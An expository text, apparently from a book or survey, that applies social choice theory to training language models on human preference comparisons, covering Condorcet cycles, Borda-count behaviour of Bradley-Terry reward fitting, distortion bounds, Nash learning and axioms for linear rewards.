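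Another response is to use chance. A maximal lottery, proposed by Germain Kreweras and developed by Peter Fishburn, gives each option a probability of winning. The probabilities are set so that if we draw one option from this lottery and another from any other lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. Such a lottery always exists, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games. If one option beats all the others, it wins with certainty.

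When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the nine ballots, the margin is 3 between B and C, 1 between A and C, and 5 between A and B, so A, B and C get probabilities of 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9. The lottery's expected margin against A is (1/9) × (−5) + (5/9) × 1 = 0, and it is also 0 against B and against C.

C is the most likely winner here, although A is both the Borda winner and Condorcet's answer. C loses only to B, which the lottery rarely picks. Without the two trios, A would be certain to win, so the trio doesn't cancel under this rule either. In Oakland, the lottery would give Hutchinson a 62 per cent chance, Manigo 33 per cent and Resnick 5 per cent.

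No alternative has majority support over the lottery in this average sense before the draw, but once an option is drawn, some majority will prefer another. For example, if the lottery picks B, seven of the nine voters would rather have A.

A maximal lottery can also fail the test of unanimity when we take people's utilities into account. Suppose three people rank four options ABDC, BCDA and CADB. Each of A, B and C beats D by 2 votes to 1, and the three form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery gives each a chance of one third. If everyone's utilities for their first to fourth choices are 10, 7, 6 and 0, the lottery's expected utility is about 5.7 for each person, and all three would rather have D for certain. If the third choice has a utility of only 4, all three prefer the lottery. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result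 in both. If it also treats all voters equally and all options equally, it must give A, B and C equal chances, with the rest going to D, and in at least one of the two cases everyone will prefer another outcome to its result.

### How often majorities cycle

Theorists usually start from a model called impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters and three options give 216 possible sets of ballots, of which 12 (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. With very many voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 9 per cent for three options, 25 per cent for five and 49 per cent for ten.

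A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that in this model the chance of having one falls as the number of voters or options increases. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, prove that with an odd number of voters, the chance always falls if we add two voters to an election with at least three options, or add an option to an election with at least three voters.

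They start from a known formula for the chance. Give each voter an independent random score between 0 and 1 for each option, and let u₁ to uₙ be the n voters' scores for A. A rival gets a lower score from voter i with probability uᵢ. Let W be the chance that this happens for more than half the voters. Once A's scores are fixed, its contests with different rivals are independent, so it beats all m − 1 of them with probability Wᵐ⁻¹. Any of the m options could be the winner, and there can't be two, so

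chance of a Condorcet winner = m × the average of Wᵐ⁻¹ over all scores.

The proofs then compare elections by adding one voter to an even-sized group or removing one from it. They rely on ties that can occur only in the even-sized group, and they don't settle the conjectures for even electorates.

If the number of voters stays fixed, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of options, m, grows. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits the exact rates to Robert May and Lisa Sauermann. With three voters, the chance shrinks like 1/√m, so multiplying the number of options by 100 reduces it to about a tenth. With five voters, it shrinks like 1/m^(2/3).

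Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, shows that some distributions make a Condorcet winner much rarer than impartial culture does, which some theorists had thought was the worst case, and calculates the lowest possible chance. If each voter picks at random from only ABC, BCA and CAB, a large electorate is almost certain to produce a cycle. If the options lie on a line from left to right and everyone prefers options closer to their own position, there is never a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats all the others.

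Public elections look much more like the second kind. Todd and Volić counted how many had a Condorcet winner.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The American elections had five candidates on average, and with five candidates impartial culture predicts failure about a quarter of the time. The online polls that had a winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options, and in such small groups some of the failures may be ties.

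*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a more varied collection, which includes sports results. In 86 per cent of its elections, one option beat all others, making it a Condorcet winner. In another 8 per cent, some option lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to another, and among rankings of cities that share was 35 per cent. When there was a Condorcet winner, every voting rule in the comparison elected it at least 88 per cent of the time overall. The Borda count did worst on Formula 1 races and seasons, at 77 per cent.

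These counts come from elections in which parties and nominations had already narrowed the field, so they are weak evidence about a choice among thousands of options, such as an AI model's possible replies. In that setting, pooling training data can produce a Borda count even though nobody chose that method. The theorems on large numbers of options assume voters rank at random, and the guarantee for a left-to-right line assumes voters agree on the order of the options along it. For populations in between, with several clusters of opinion and several issues at once, no general theorem establishes how the chance of a cycle changes as options are added, or how large the hidden cyclic part is when no cycle appears.

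## Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

Companies that train language models on human judgements usually show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than asking for utilities or full rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one response names Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that this may have changed. The person prefers the second. That question had a right answer, but many prompts don't, and people's choices on those prompts differ because they want different things.

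### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts with a model that already imitates good responses written by people. The company then collects comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that

chance of choosing x over y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

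The chance that x is chosen is 50 per cent if the two rewards are equal, 73 per cent if x's reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Adding 10 to every reward leaves this sum unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between rewards.

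A language model's policy gives each possible response a probability. The last step looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ × (divergence of π from the reference model),

where the reference is the model from before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The penalty τ discourages the policy from exploiting faults in the reward model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/τ), so a small τ turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

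Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also assumes a single reward for everybody, and what follows applies to both methods.

### Strong preferences count for less

Suppose each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The steepness β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. If everyone had the same utilities, fitting one reward to their comparisons would recover those utilities, apart from the unit and the zero point. When people differ, the same method has to fit one reward to a mixture of curves.

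| How much someone prefers x to y | Chance of choosing x, with β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 95% |
| 1 | 99% |

The first 0.4 of preference adds 38 percentage points to the probability of choosing x, and the remaining 0.6 adds only 11. The curve flattens because someone with a mild preference already chooses x most of the time.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer x by 0.4 and 40 per cent prefer y by 1. The first group chooses x 88 per cent of the time and the second 0.7 per cent of the time, so x wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007, or 53 per cent of comparisons, and its reward is about 0.125 higher. But y has the higher average utility, because the average difference between x and y is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the resulting policy chooses x 53 per cent of the time with a penalty of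 τ = 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time with τ = 0.02.

If everyone instead preferred x by 0.025, x would also win 53 per cent of comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person the fit describes a "mythical user". Here the mythical user has a slight preference for x that nobody in the population shares. If each person gives one anonymous comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help tell them apart.

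The error would disappear if the chance of choosing x rose linearly with the difference in utility, because the pooled win rate would then depend only on the average difference. The logistic curve is nearly straight when β is small. At β = 1, x wins 47 per cent of comparisons and y correctly gets the higher reward. The order reverses when β rises above about 3.76, so in this example less noisy answers lead to the wrong choice.

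### What the variance does

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell started this line of work in 2023 with *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. They proposed learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that disagreement remains visible.

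Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work out how the pooled win rate differs from the one that the average person would produce. Let m be the average of β(u(x) − u(y)) over the population and v its variance. The same expansion that we used for Jensen's inequality gives

pooled win rate of x ≈ σ(m) + σ″(m)v/2.

Standard training in effect leaves out the last term. This term is positive when m is below zero and negative when m is above zero, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent. In the example with β = 1, m is −0.16 and v is 0.47. The formula gives 46.0 per cent plus a correction of 0.5 points, for a total of 46.5 per cent, close to the true 46.7. With β = 5, it gives 31 per cent plus 48 points, for a total of 79 per cent, far above the true 53. The correction is therefore reliable only when people's preferences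 are fairly close together.

Pooling comparisons can put two responses in the wrong order only if people's preferences are spread asymmetrically around the average, such as when a large group has a mild preference and a smaller group strongly holds the opposite preference. If the spread is symmetric, the pooled win rate is on the same side of 50 per cent as the win rate for someone with the average preference, however widely people's preferences vary.

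Shirali and colleagues add the variance term to DPO. They can't estimate it from anonymous single comparisons, so they pair each comparison with another by the same person. They also prove that no method can learn to rank responses by average utility without any information about who gave which answer.

The average can still be a reasonable goal. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities, such as the average, ranks responses the same way for all utilities that fit the same choices. Ranking responses by the minimum utility fails this test because it depends on how well off people are relative to one another, which their choices don't reveal.

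### A Borda count that nobody chose

With more than two responses, the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn rival must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. If the prediction were too low, raising that response's reward would improve the fit. Since a response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

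The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929 in a paper on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan and his co-authors applied the result to the training of AI models. The result assumes that there is plenty of data, that each response has a separate reward, and that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool.

We can try it on the nine ballots from the section on rankings, where four people rank the three options ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. Suppose people always choose the option they rank higher, and we sample all pairs equally often.

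| Comparison | People who choose the first option | Prediction of the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 78% | 61% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% |
| C over A | 56% | 39% |

The fit gives B and C equal rewards and puts A ahead of both by 0.45, matching the Borda count, in which A won and B and C tied. Every prediction is 17 percentage points too low. This gap is Zwicker's cyclic part, written as a share of the votes, so the fit keeps the Borda scores and discards the cycle. No choice of rewards could have kept the cycle. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, n options have n(n − 1)/2 win rates, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. With ten responses, nine parameters have to fit 45 win rates.

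A Borda count often favours a response that many people find tolerable. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equal groups.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

These utilities already include the steepness. The medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others and gets the highest reward, although its average utility is the lowest. Groups 1 and 2 would rather have a coin toss between short and long, which is worth 2 to each of them, than the medium summary. Group 3 prefers the medium summary, so the groups don't unanimously reject it.

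### Choosing the winner by choosing the pairs

A Borda score is a win rate against other responses, so it depends on which ones the company samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people give y₁, y₂ and y₃ utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4, so y₂ is best. It beats y₁ by only 50.2 per cent to 49.8, but y₁ beats y₃ 57 per cent of the time and y₂ beats y₃ only 52 per cent of the time.

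If y₃ makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and y₁ and y₂ split the rest equally, y₂ gets the highest reward. If y₃ makes up 4 per cent, y₁ does. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the result holds even with unlimited data.

Near-copies of a response have the same effect. A language model may produce the same answer in 20 wordings, and each counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

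Leaving out a pair altogether can change the result even more. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this for a majority cycle. In our nine ballots, any of the three options can win, depending on which pair is left out.

| Pairs that people compare | Order of the fitted rewards |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, then B and C tied |
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C |
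| B with C, C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B |

If the training data include only two of the pairs, the rewards match every recorded win rate exactly, so checking the model against that data would reveal no problem.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur with real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities from the answers for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled also changed the Borda winner. Because the utilities were inferred and nobody compared two responses from an AI model,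 the study shows that the reversal can occur with realistic disagreement, but not how common it is in training.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. In the example with x and y, suppose the 60 per cent value x at 0.4 and y at 0, and the 40 per cent value x at 0 and y at 1. The average utilities are 0.24 for x and 0.4 for y, so choosing x gives a ratio of 1.67. The distortion is the highest such ratio over all possible populations with utilities between 0 and 1.

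They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The bound compares two slopes of the logistic curve. With β = 5, a very mild preference moves the chance of choosing x by 1.25 per unit of utility, but a preference of 1 moves it by only 0.49. The ratio of these is 2.53, which is D.

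The proof that the loss is unavoidable uses a population in which every response wins half its comparisons with every other. Suppose 11.2 per cent of people value a special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. With β = 5, the minority's strong preference for the special response balances the majority's weak preference against it. The special response has an average utility of 0.112, against 0.044 for each of the others. No method can tell from the comparisons which response is special, so with a long list of responses any method will probably choose one with about 2.5 times less average utility.

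If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in that person's answers. Even then, the bound holds for every rule, including the Borda count, that rarely selects a response that loses to all the others.

For standard training that doesn't keep the model close to a reference model, Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion is at least about β for large β and never more than D². This left a wide gap between the bounds, which are roughly 10 and 25 at β = 10.

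Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since closed most of the gap by proving an upper bound of 2D, which is also close to β when β is large. They say their proof still works if some responses are sampled more often than others. Halpern and colleagues' survey, published four months later, gives only the older bound.

| β | Unavoidable (D) | Borda, bound of 2025 (D²) | Borda, bound of 2026 (2D) |
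|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The older bound is still better when β is below about 3.8, and the exact worst case for moderate β is unknown. To get a sense of realistic values, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1 per cent of the time a person picks the worst possible response over the best. This makes β about 4.6 and D about 2.34.

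Some companies replace the answers to each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rewards then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Alipour and Goyal prove the same bound of 2D for this rule. Counting only first choices is much worse, because the loss can grow exponentially with β or in proportion to the number of responses. They leave open which deterministic rule is best.

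Alipour and Goyal also see a weakness in distortion as a measure. People in the model respond to differences in utility, but distortion is a ratio. If one response is worth 0.01 to everybody and another 0.03, choosing the worse one triples the distortion but gives each person only 0.02 less utility.

### Staying close to a reference model

So far we have assumed that the policy is free to choose the response with the highest reward. In practice it has to stay near the reference model, which can make the loss far greater. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β.

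Their construction has three responses, a, b and c. In our numerical example, β = 5 and a majority of 97 per cent value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 3 per cent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. The company samples c about 150 times as often as either a or b, so nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. In these, a wins 3.2 per cent of the time and b wins 3.6 per cent, because the minority nearly always chooses b over c. So b gets a higher reward than a, although a has an average utility of 0.194 and b only 0.03.

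This would do no harm if the policy could choose c, which has the highest reward and average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c, and produces a and b about half the time each. A policy that stays close to the reference model can shift nearly all its probability to a or to b, but can't give much to c. Standard training selects b, which is more than six times worse than a. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02 per cent is enough to cause this, and b is then 500 times worse.

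The example requires a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the loss can be this severe if the company takes the obvious precaution of drawing its comparisons from the reference model. The researchers prove that the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They mention Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same kind of reward to users' choices, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

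### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed another method that avoids the single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. The result is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt and no reference model. If there is a reference model, the policy and its opponent both have to stay close to it.

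Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is at most D, the lowest that any method can guarantee from single comparisons. This holds for any reference model, any limit on the distance from it, and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. The proof uses the two slopes from before. If U(x) and U(y) are the average utilities of x and y, then with β = 5

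win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y).

If a person prefers x, the left side is at most 1.25 times the difference in utility, because the curve is never steeper than 1.25. If they prefer y, the curve falls by at least 0.49 per unit. The inequality therefore holds for each person, and averaging over people preserves it because the right side is linear.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the allowed policy with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore 1.25 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best policy's, and the best policy's average utility is at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

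The guarantee gives Nash learning a better worst case, but it can still choose badly. In the example with x and y, x wins 53 per cent of comparisons, so Nash learning also selects x and loses the same factor of 1.67. When majorities form a cycle, it has to randomise between responses, which Pásztor and colleagues consider a drawback where users need consistent answers.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population and, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes, doesn't extend to subgroups. Selecting x gives the 40 per cent nothing when they could have had 1, so for them the ratio is infinite. Training a separate policy for every combination of overlapping groups would avoid this, but ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations, each with only a small share of the data.

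### When everybody agrees

Under the conditions that make pooled training a Borda count, it respects a unanimous preference between two responses. If everyone prefers P to Q, each person is more likely to choose P over any given rival than to choose Q over that rival. P therefore has a higher win rate against a random rival and gets a higher reward.

The conclusion can fail if some pairs are missing. Suppose three equal groups rank four responses, from best to worst, as PQRS, RSPQ and SPQR, and people always choose the response they rank higher. Everyone prefers P to Q. But if people compare only Q with R, R with S, and S with P, the first response in each pair wins two thirds of the time. The fitted reward then drops by 0.69 at each step from Q to R to S to P, which puts Q 2.08 above P. Sampling all pairs equally often would put P above Q.

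Even with ideal sampling, the response with the highest learned reward can be one that everyone would give up for a lottery over other responses. Suppose there are ten equal groups, each with a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. An eleventh, bland response is worth 0.05 to everybody. With β = 5, the bland response wins 50.7 per cent of its comparisons with each favourite, because nine groups out of ten slightly prefer it. It gets the highest reward, and Nash learning selects it too. But if the model picked one of the ten favourites at random, everyone would have an expected utility of 0.1, twice what the bland response gives them, so they would all prefer the random choice. If each person's threshold for accepting a response is above 0.05, nobody finds the bland response acceptable either.

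The protection for two responses depends on giving each response its own reward. A company can't do this for responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features that many responses share.

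## Losing a unanimous preference when the reward model is too simple

Sharing features ties the rewards of different responses together. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response is a list of numbers, such as (x₁, x₂), and its reward is a weighted sum,

r = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂,

with the same weights for every response. Each person also ranks responses by a weighted sum, but with weights of their own. "Linear" here describes how the reward depends on a response's features, whereas the linear rules of earlier sections add up people's utilities.

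A linear reward can't express every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with one feature and three responses, whose feature values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces any of the other four rankings. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium response best, no weight ranks that response first.

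### The theorem

Training picks the weights that minimise a total loss. Whenever somebody prefers a to b, the total includes ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), where ℓ is a function that is never negative. For the Bradley-Terry model, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues' theorem covers every ℓ that meets two conditions:

- Some difference in reward gives a lower loss than no difference.
- ℓ is convex and never decreases, or it is strictly convex.

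For any such loss, they construct a case in which everyone ranks a above b but the fitted reward ranks b above a. In the same case, a majority agrees on a complete ranking that the reward model could express with some choice of weights, but training doesn't find it.

Everyone in the example ranks every response, so missing data can't explain this result. If each response had its own reward, a Bradley-Terry fit to these complete rankings would always respect unanimous preferences. The reward model can also express the unanimous preference, since each person's own weights express it.

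### An example with six responses

An example of the construction uses two features, detail and warmth, each measured from some baseline. Response X scores (2, 1), Y scores (1, 1) and Z scores (0, 0). Three quarters of people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, so they rank X first, then Y, then Z. The other quarter dislike detail and don't care about warmth, with weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the responses in the reverse order.

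X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each with 75 per cent of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit makes the step from Z to Y as large as the step from Y to X. Moving from Z to Y adds a unit of detail and a unit of warmth, worth θ₁ + θ₂, while moving from Y to X adds only a unit of detail, worth θ₁. The steps are equal only if θ₂ = 0. The best θ₁ then solves σ(θ₁) + σ(2θ₁) = 1.5, which gives θ₁ ≈ 0.756. The fitted reward gives warmth no weight, although three quarters of people care about it more than about detail.

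Now we add a near-copy of each response: X′ at (1.99, 1), Y′ at (0.99, 1) and Z′ at (−0.01, 0.005). Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. (The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, with which they would prefer Z. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that correcting it saves the result.)

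Each original pair now appears in four versions: X with Y, X with Y′, X′ with Y and X′ with Y′. Because the copies are so close to the originals, the best weights barely change.

| Response | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| Y | 4 | −1 | 0.76 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.0075 |

With a positive weight on detail, the reward model ranks Z′ above Z only if the weight on warmth is more than twice as large. The best weights that do this are about 0.35 for detail and 0.69 for warmth. Compared with the original fit, they reduce the average person's loss on the unanimous pair by about 0.004, but increase it by about 0.12 on the other 14 pairs. Z and Z′ are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly changes the total loss.

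Choosing Z over Z′ does little harm, but an optimiser can extend the same mistake to responses that nobody compared. Suppose it finds one at (3, −1.5), which is very detailed and rather cold. Its reward is about 2.25, higher than X's. The majority's utility for it is −1.5 and the minority's is −3, so everyone ranks it below X, Y and Z.

### Why large differences dominate

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the size of the weights to a budget. When people disagree about two responses, a large difference in reward raises the loss, because some of them chose the response with the lower reward, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different responses, or along a common direction, then have the most influence on how training divides the budget between features.

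They show the effect with a single person and an explicit limit on the weights. In a numerical version, the three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the person's weights are 0.5 and 1, so the third response is slightly better than the second. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are close to 1 and 0, which put the second response above the third. Two of the three comparisons depend almost entirely on the first feature, so training puts nearly all the allowed weight on it. Without the limit, training could scale up the person's own weights and fit all three comparisons as closely as we liked.

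### Imposing the conditions directly

One possible fix is to replace individual comparisons with the majority's preference on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that the reward then matches the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. But they also prove that, when rewards are linear, no rule using only majority preferences always respects unanimous ones.

The proof uses nine responses and four features. Eight of the responses have +1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth has 0.2 on all four. The ninth can never rank first. If all four weights are 1, for example, it scores 0.8 and four others score 1. Suppose that, among five people, a majority prefers the ninth response to each of the others. Whichever response the rule ranks above it, there is a set of ballots with exactly the same majorities on which all five people prefer the ninth response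 to that one. Because the rule uses only the majorities, it gives the same ranking on those ballots and so contradicts a unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues propose a fix that uses both majority and unanimous preferences. It scores each response by its majority wins, as the Copeland rule does, and then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring response that can go there, given the places already filled, under some set of weights that respects every unanimous preference. In the example with six responses, the result is the majority's ranking: X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z. The method satisfies both conditions. It also always ranks a response first if a majority does, and a winning response still wins if somebody moves it up their ranking.

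Checking whether a response can take a given place in the ranking requires solving a linear program, which means searching for weights that satisfy a list of inequalities. With 2,000 responses, there could be about two million linear programs. The method also requires every unanimous preference and majority verdict, but companies usually collect only a few comparisons from each person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information by sampling, or by fitting weights to each person's answers.

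The repair gives up consistency between groups, a condition that the Borda count satisfies. Ge and colleagues describe a group of five people and a group of three. Each group's votes produce the same ranking of seven responses, with a first and b second, but when the groups vote together, b beats a. The method also determines only the order of the rewards. The last step of training depends on their size, so somebody still has to decide how far apart they should be.

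Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that weights can express each person's ranking. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and use a single linear program to find the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. Suppose the short, medium and long responses are at 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks the medium one first and the long one second. A weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the medium response then give rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2. When majorities form a cycle, the method drops some majority preferences but no unanimous ones. New responses have no corrections, so a company has to score them with the weights alone, and unanimous preferences are no longer guaranteed to be kept.

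### Whether richer reward models help

A linear reward can give each response any value if enough features distinguish the responses. For m responses in general position, meaning that no special alignment makes some of them redundant, m − 1 features are enough. Five suitable features would therefore protect Z′ in our example, but 2,000 responses could require 1,999.

A curved reward function can still lose a unanimous preference if its complexity is fixed in advance. Hollender and Kraiczy's argument starts with a linear case. Suppose two thirds of people care only about the first feature and one third only about the second, and four responses have feature values (0, 0), (1.52, −2.04), (1.88, −2.75) and (0.001, 0.001). Everyone prefers the last response to the first because it is better on both features. But the fitted weights are both close to −1, so the last response gets a lower reward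 than the first. These weights fit the other comparisons well. For instance, two thirds of people prefer the second response to the first, and its reward is about −1.52 + 2.04 = 0.52, compared with 0 for the first.

For polynomials of any fixed degree, Hollender and Kraiczy choose enough responses that only one polynomial fits the comparisons best, and its value falls when both features improve. Their construction uses eight responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a limit on the size of their parameters.

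Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask what richer features do to the overall fit. They measure how much a reward's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any prediction of the win rates could achieve, and split this excess into two parts:

excess loss = D(p, p̃) + D(p̃, q).

Here p is the actual win rate for a pair, q is the reward model's prediction, and p̃ is the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as identical. The second, the agreement cost, comes from win rates that the reward can't reproduce, for example when they form a cycle.

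In their example, three responses at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. No rewards can reproduce the cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same reward.

| Features the model uses | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Adding the second feature reveals the cycle without improving the fit. Dong and colleagues prove that, as features are added, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the data and may lie between the smallest and the largest.

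Lower bounds alone don't show that the total ever rises. If a richer model keeps all the features of a simpler one, it can represent any reward the simpler one could, so its best fit to the same data is at least as good. It can fit worse only if something restricts its rewards or training fails to find the best one.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. By the argument about nested features, this can't happen when the rewards are fitted perfectly, so the intermediate optimum may partly reflect how they fitted the rewards. In another simulation, they alternated for ten rounds between fitting the reward and shifting the data towards responses it scored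 highly, and the total excess loss rose.

The loss does not measure unanimity. Reversing Z and Z′ avoided a much larger loss elsewhere, so a reward model can reach its lowest possible loss and still rank two options the opposite way from everyone.

### Choosing the comparisons

A company could change which responses people compare instead of changing the reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The guarantee also covers responses that nobody has compared.

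For the Bradley-Terry loss, we can see why. Let t be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = ln(2 cosh(t/2)) − t/2.

The first term is the same whichever response wins. Its average over all directions depends on the size of the weights but not on their direction. The second term makes the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of people's weights, with each person's weights first scaled to length 1. If everyone prefers a to b, this average must also score a above b.

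In the example of detail and warmth, the majority's weights scale to (0.32, 0.95) and the minority's stay at (−1, 0). The weighted average is about (−0.01, 0.71), which correctly puts Z′ above Z. But it also puts Y slightly above X, although 75 per cent of people prefer X. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise find that balanced comparisons don't guarantee agreement with the majority.

### Large reward models and real data

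In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a short summary of the 2024 work, Micha (2025) concludes that the usual way of training on human feedback is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". A typical large reward model is a language model whose last layer computes a weighted sum of learned features. Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly if training adjusts only that layer, but companies typically train the features at the same time, as Dong and colleagues note.

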